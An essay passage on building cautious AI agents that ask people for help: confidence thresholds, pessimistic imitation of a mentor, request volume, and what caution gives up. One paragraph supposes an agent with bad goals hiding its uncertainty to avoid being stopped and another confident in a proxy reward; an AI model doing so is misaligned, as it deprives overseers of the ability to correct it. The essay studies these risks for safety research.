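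Developers can adjust a threshold if they know how confidence relates to accuracy. Plaut and coauthors tested 15 language models on multiple-choice questions and found that chat models' probabilities don't match their actual accuracy, but are higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Suppose a model gives its right answers a probability of 0.9 and its wrong answers 0.8. A cutoff of 0.85 would separate them, but developers need questions with known answers to find that cutoff. No such questions exist for a situation nobody has faced, and the old cutoff may not apply.

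### Help from people who don't know either

In most of these tests, somebody knows the right answer, as the owner of the Bitcoin knows which address to use. But a manager asked about the mailbox scan may have no settled view. The pessimistic imitator would still treat the manager's choice as evidence about a fixed policy. In the earlier example, it stopped asking after two choices, however long the manager had thought about them.

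Cohen and Hutter warn that a mentor may fail to recognize a sequence of actions that leads to disaster, even one the mentor would never carry out. This is a good reason to let the mentor choose the action instead of asking the mentor to approve the agent's proposal. An engineer running the chemical plant by hand would be very unlikely to produce the ten thousand valve settings by accident, but might approve them if the agent presented them as an improvement.

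Asking a manager can still help when nobody has an answer yet. The manager can consult the staff, ask a lawyer or try the scan on a few volunteers' mailboxes, and has some authority to decide for the company. The agent could say that it has found no precedent, so that the manager doesn't mistake the question for a routine one. The agent would have to wait while the manager decides.

An agent could make too many requests for a person to consider each one carefully. If it takes 50,000 actions a day and asks about 1% of them, it makes 500 requests. At 30 seconds each, these would take a person more than four hours, and difficult requests would need longer. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) analyzes a cheaper arrangement, in which a weaker model keeps estimating its chance of success and defers to a stronger model when that is worthwhile. The stronger model may solve harder coding problems,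 but if both models learned from the same human writing, they may share a gap in their commonsense defaults.

Plaut argues that developers shouldn't deploy agents in high-stakes work unless people can supervise them at least partly, but expects commercial pressure to push the other way. Another objection is that an agent with bad goals could hide its uncertainty to avoid being stopped. Plaut agrees that it probably would, but intends the method as part of training, before such goals form. An agent unsure of its objective has a reason to ask, because the answer helps it do better. That reply is reasonable for an agent that is unsure, but it doesn't address one that has already become confident in a proxy reward.

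### What caution gives up

An agent that avoids the unfamiliar will miss good surprises as well as bad ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that their robot would avoid an unexpected pot of gold just as it avoids lava. A Go-playing agent of this kind might never have played Move 37. Cohen and colleagues expect that a KL limit strong enough to prevent radically inhuman behavior would also hold back superhuman performance, and they describe their aim as "non-catastrophic, decently-superhuman performance".

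A cautious agent can still do more than copy people. Cohen and Hutter give the example of a mentor who flips a coin to choose between two actions, one worth 1 point and the other half a point. The mentor averages 0.75 points, but the pessimistic agent learns to choose the better action more than half the time, at any level of pessimism. They argue informally that people often overlook patterns that their own observations make 99% certain, and that an agent could use those patterns while remaining 99% pessimistic. It would gain most where it has plenty of evidence, and could still miss discoveries that require going well beyond the evidence.

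Developers can recover some of those discoveries by letting agents experiment where mistakes do little harm. An agent could test strange valve schedules in a simulator and then on a small pilot plant, with engineers watching for corrosion, before anyone used one at full scale. The mailbox scan is harder to test this way, since even a small trial exposes real people's mail.

Stopping can also cause damage. An agent that quits halfway through a valve schedule might leave a reactor heating up with its cooling shut off, and one that pauses while moving a database might leave two incomplete copies. The proof for agents without a mentor assumes a fallback already known to be safe. To meet that assumption for the valve schedule, engineers would have to work out a safe shutdown for each stage, including those they didn't understand, before the agent started.
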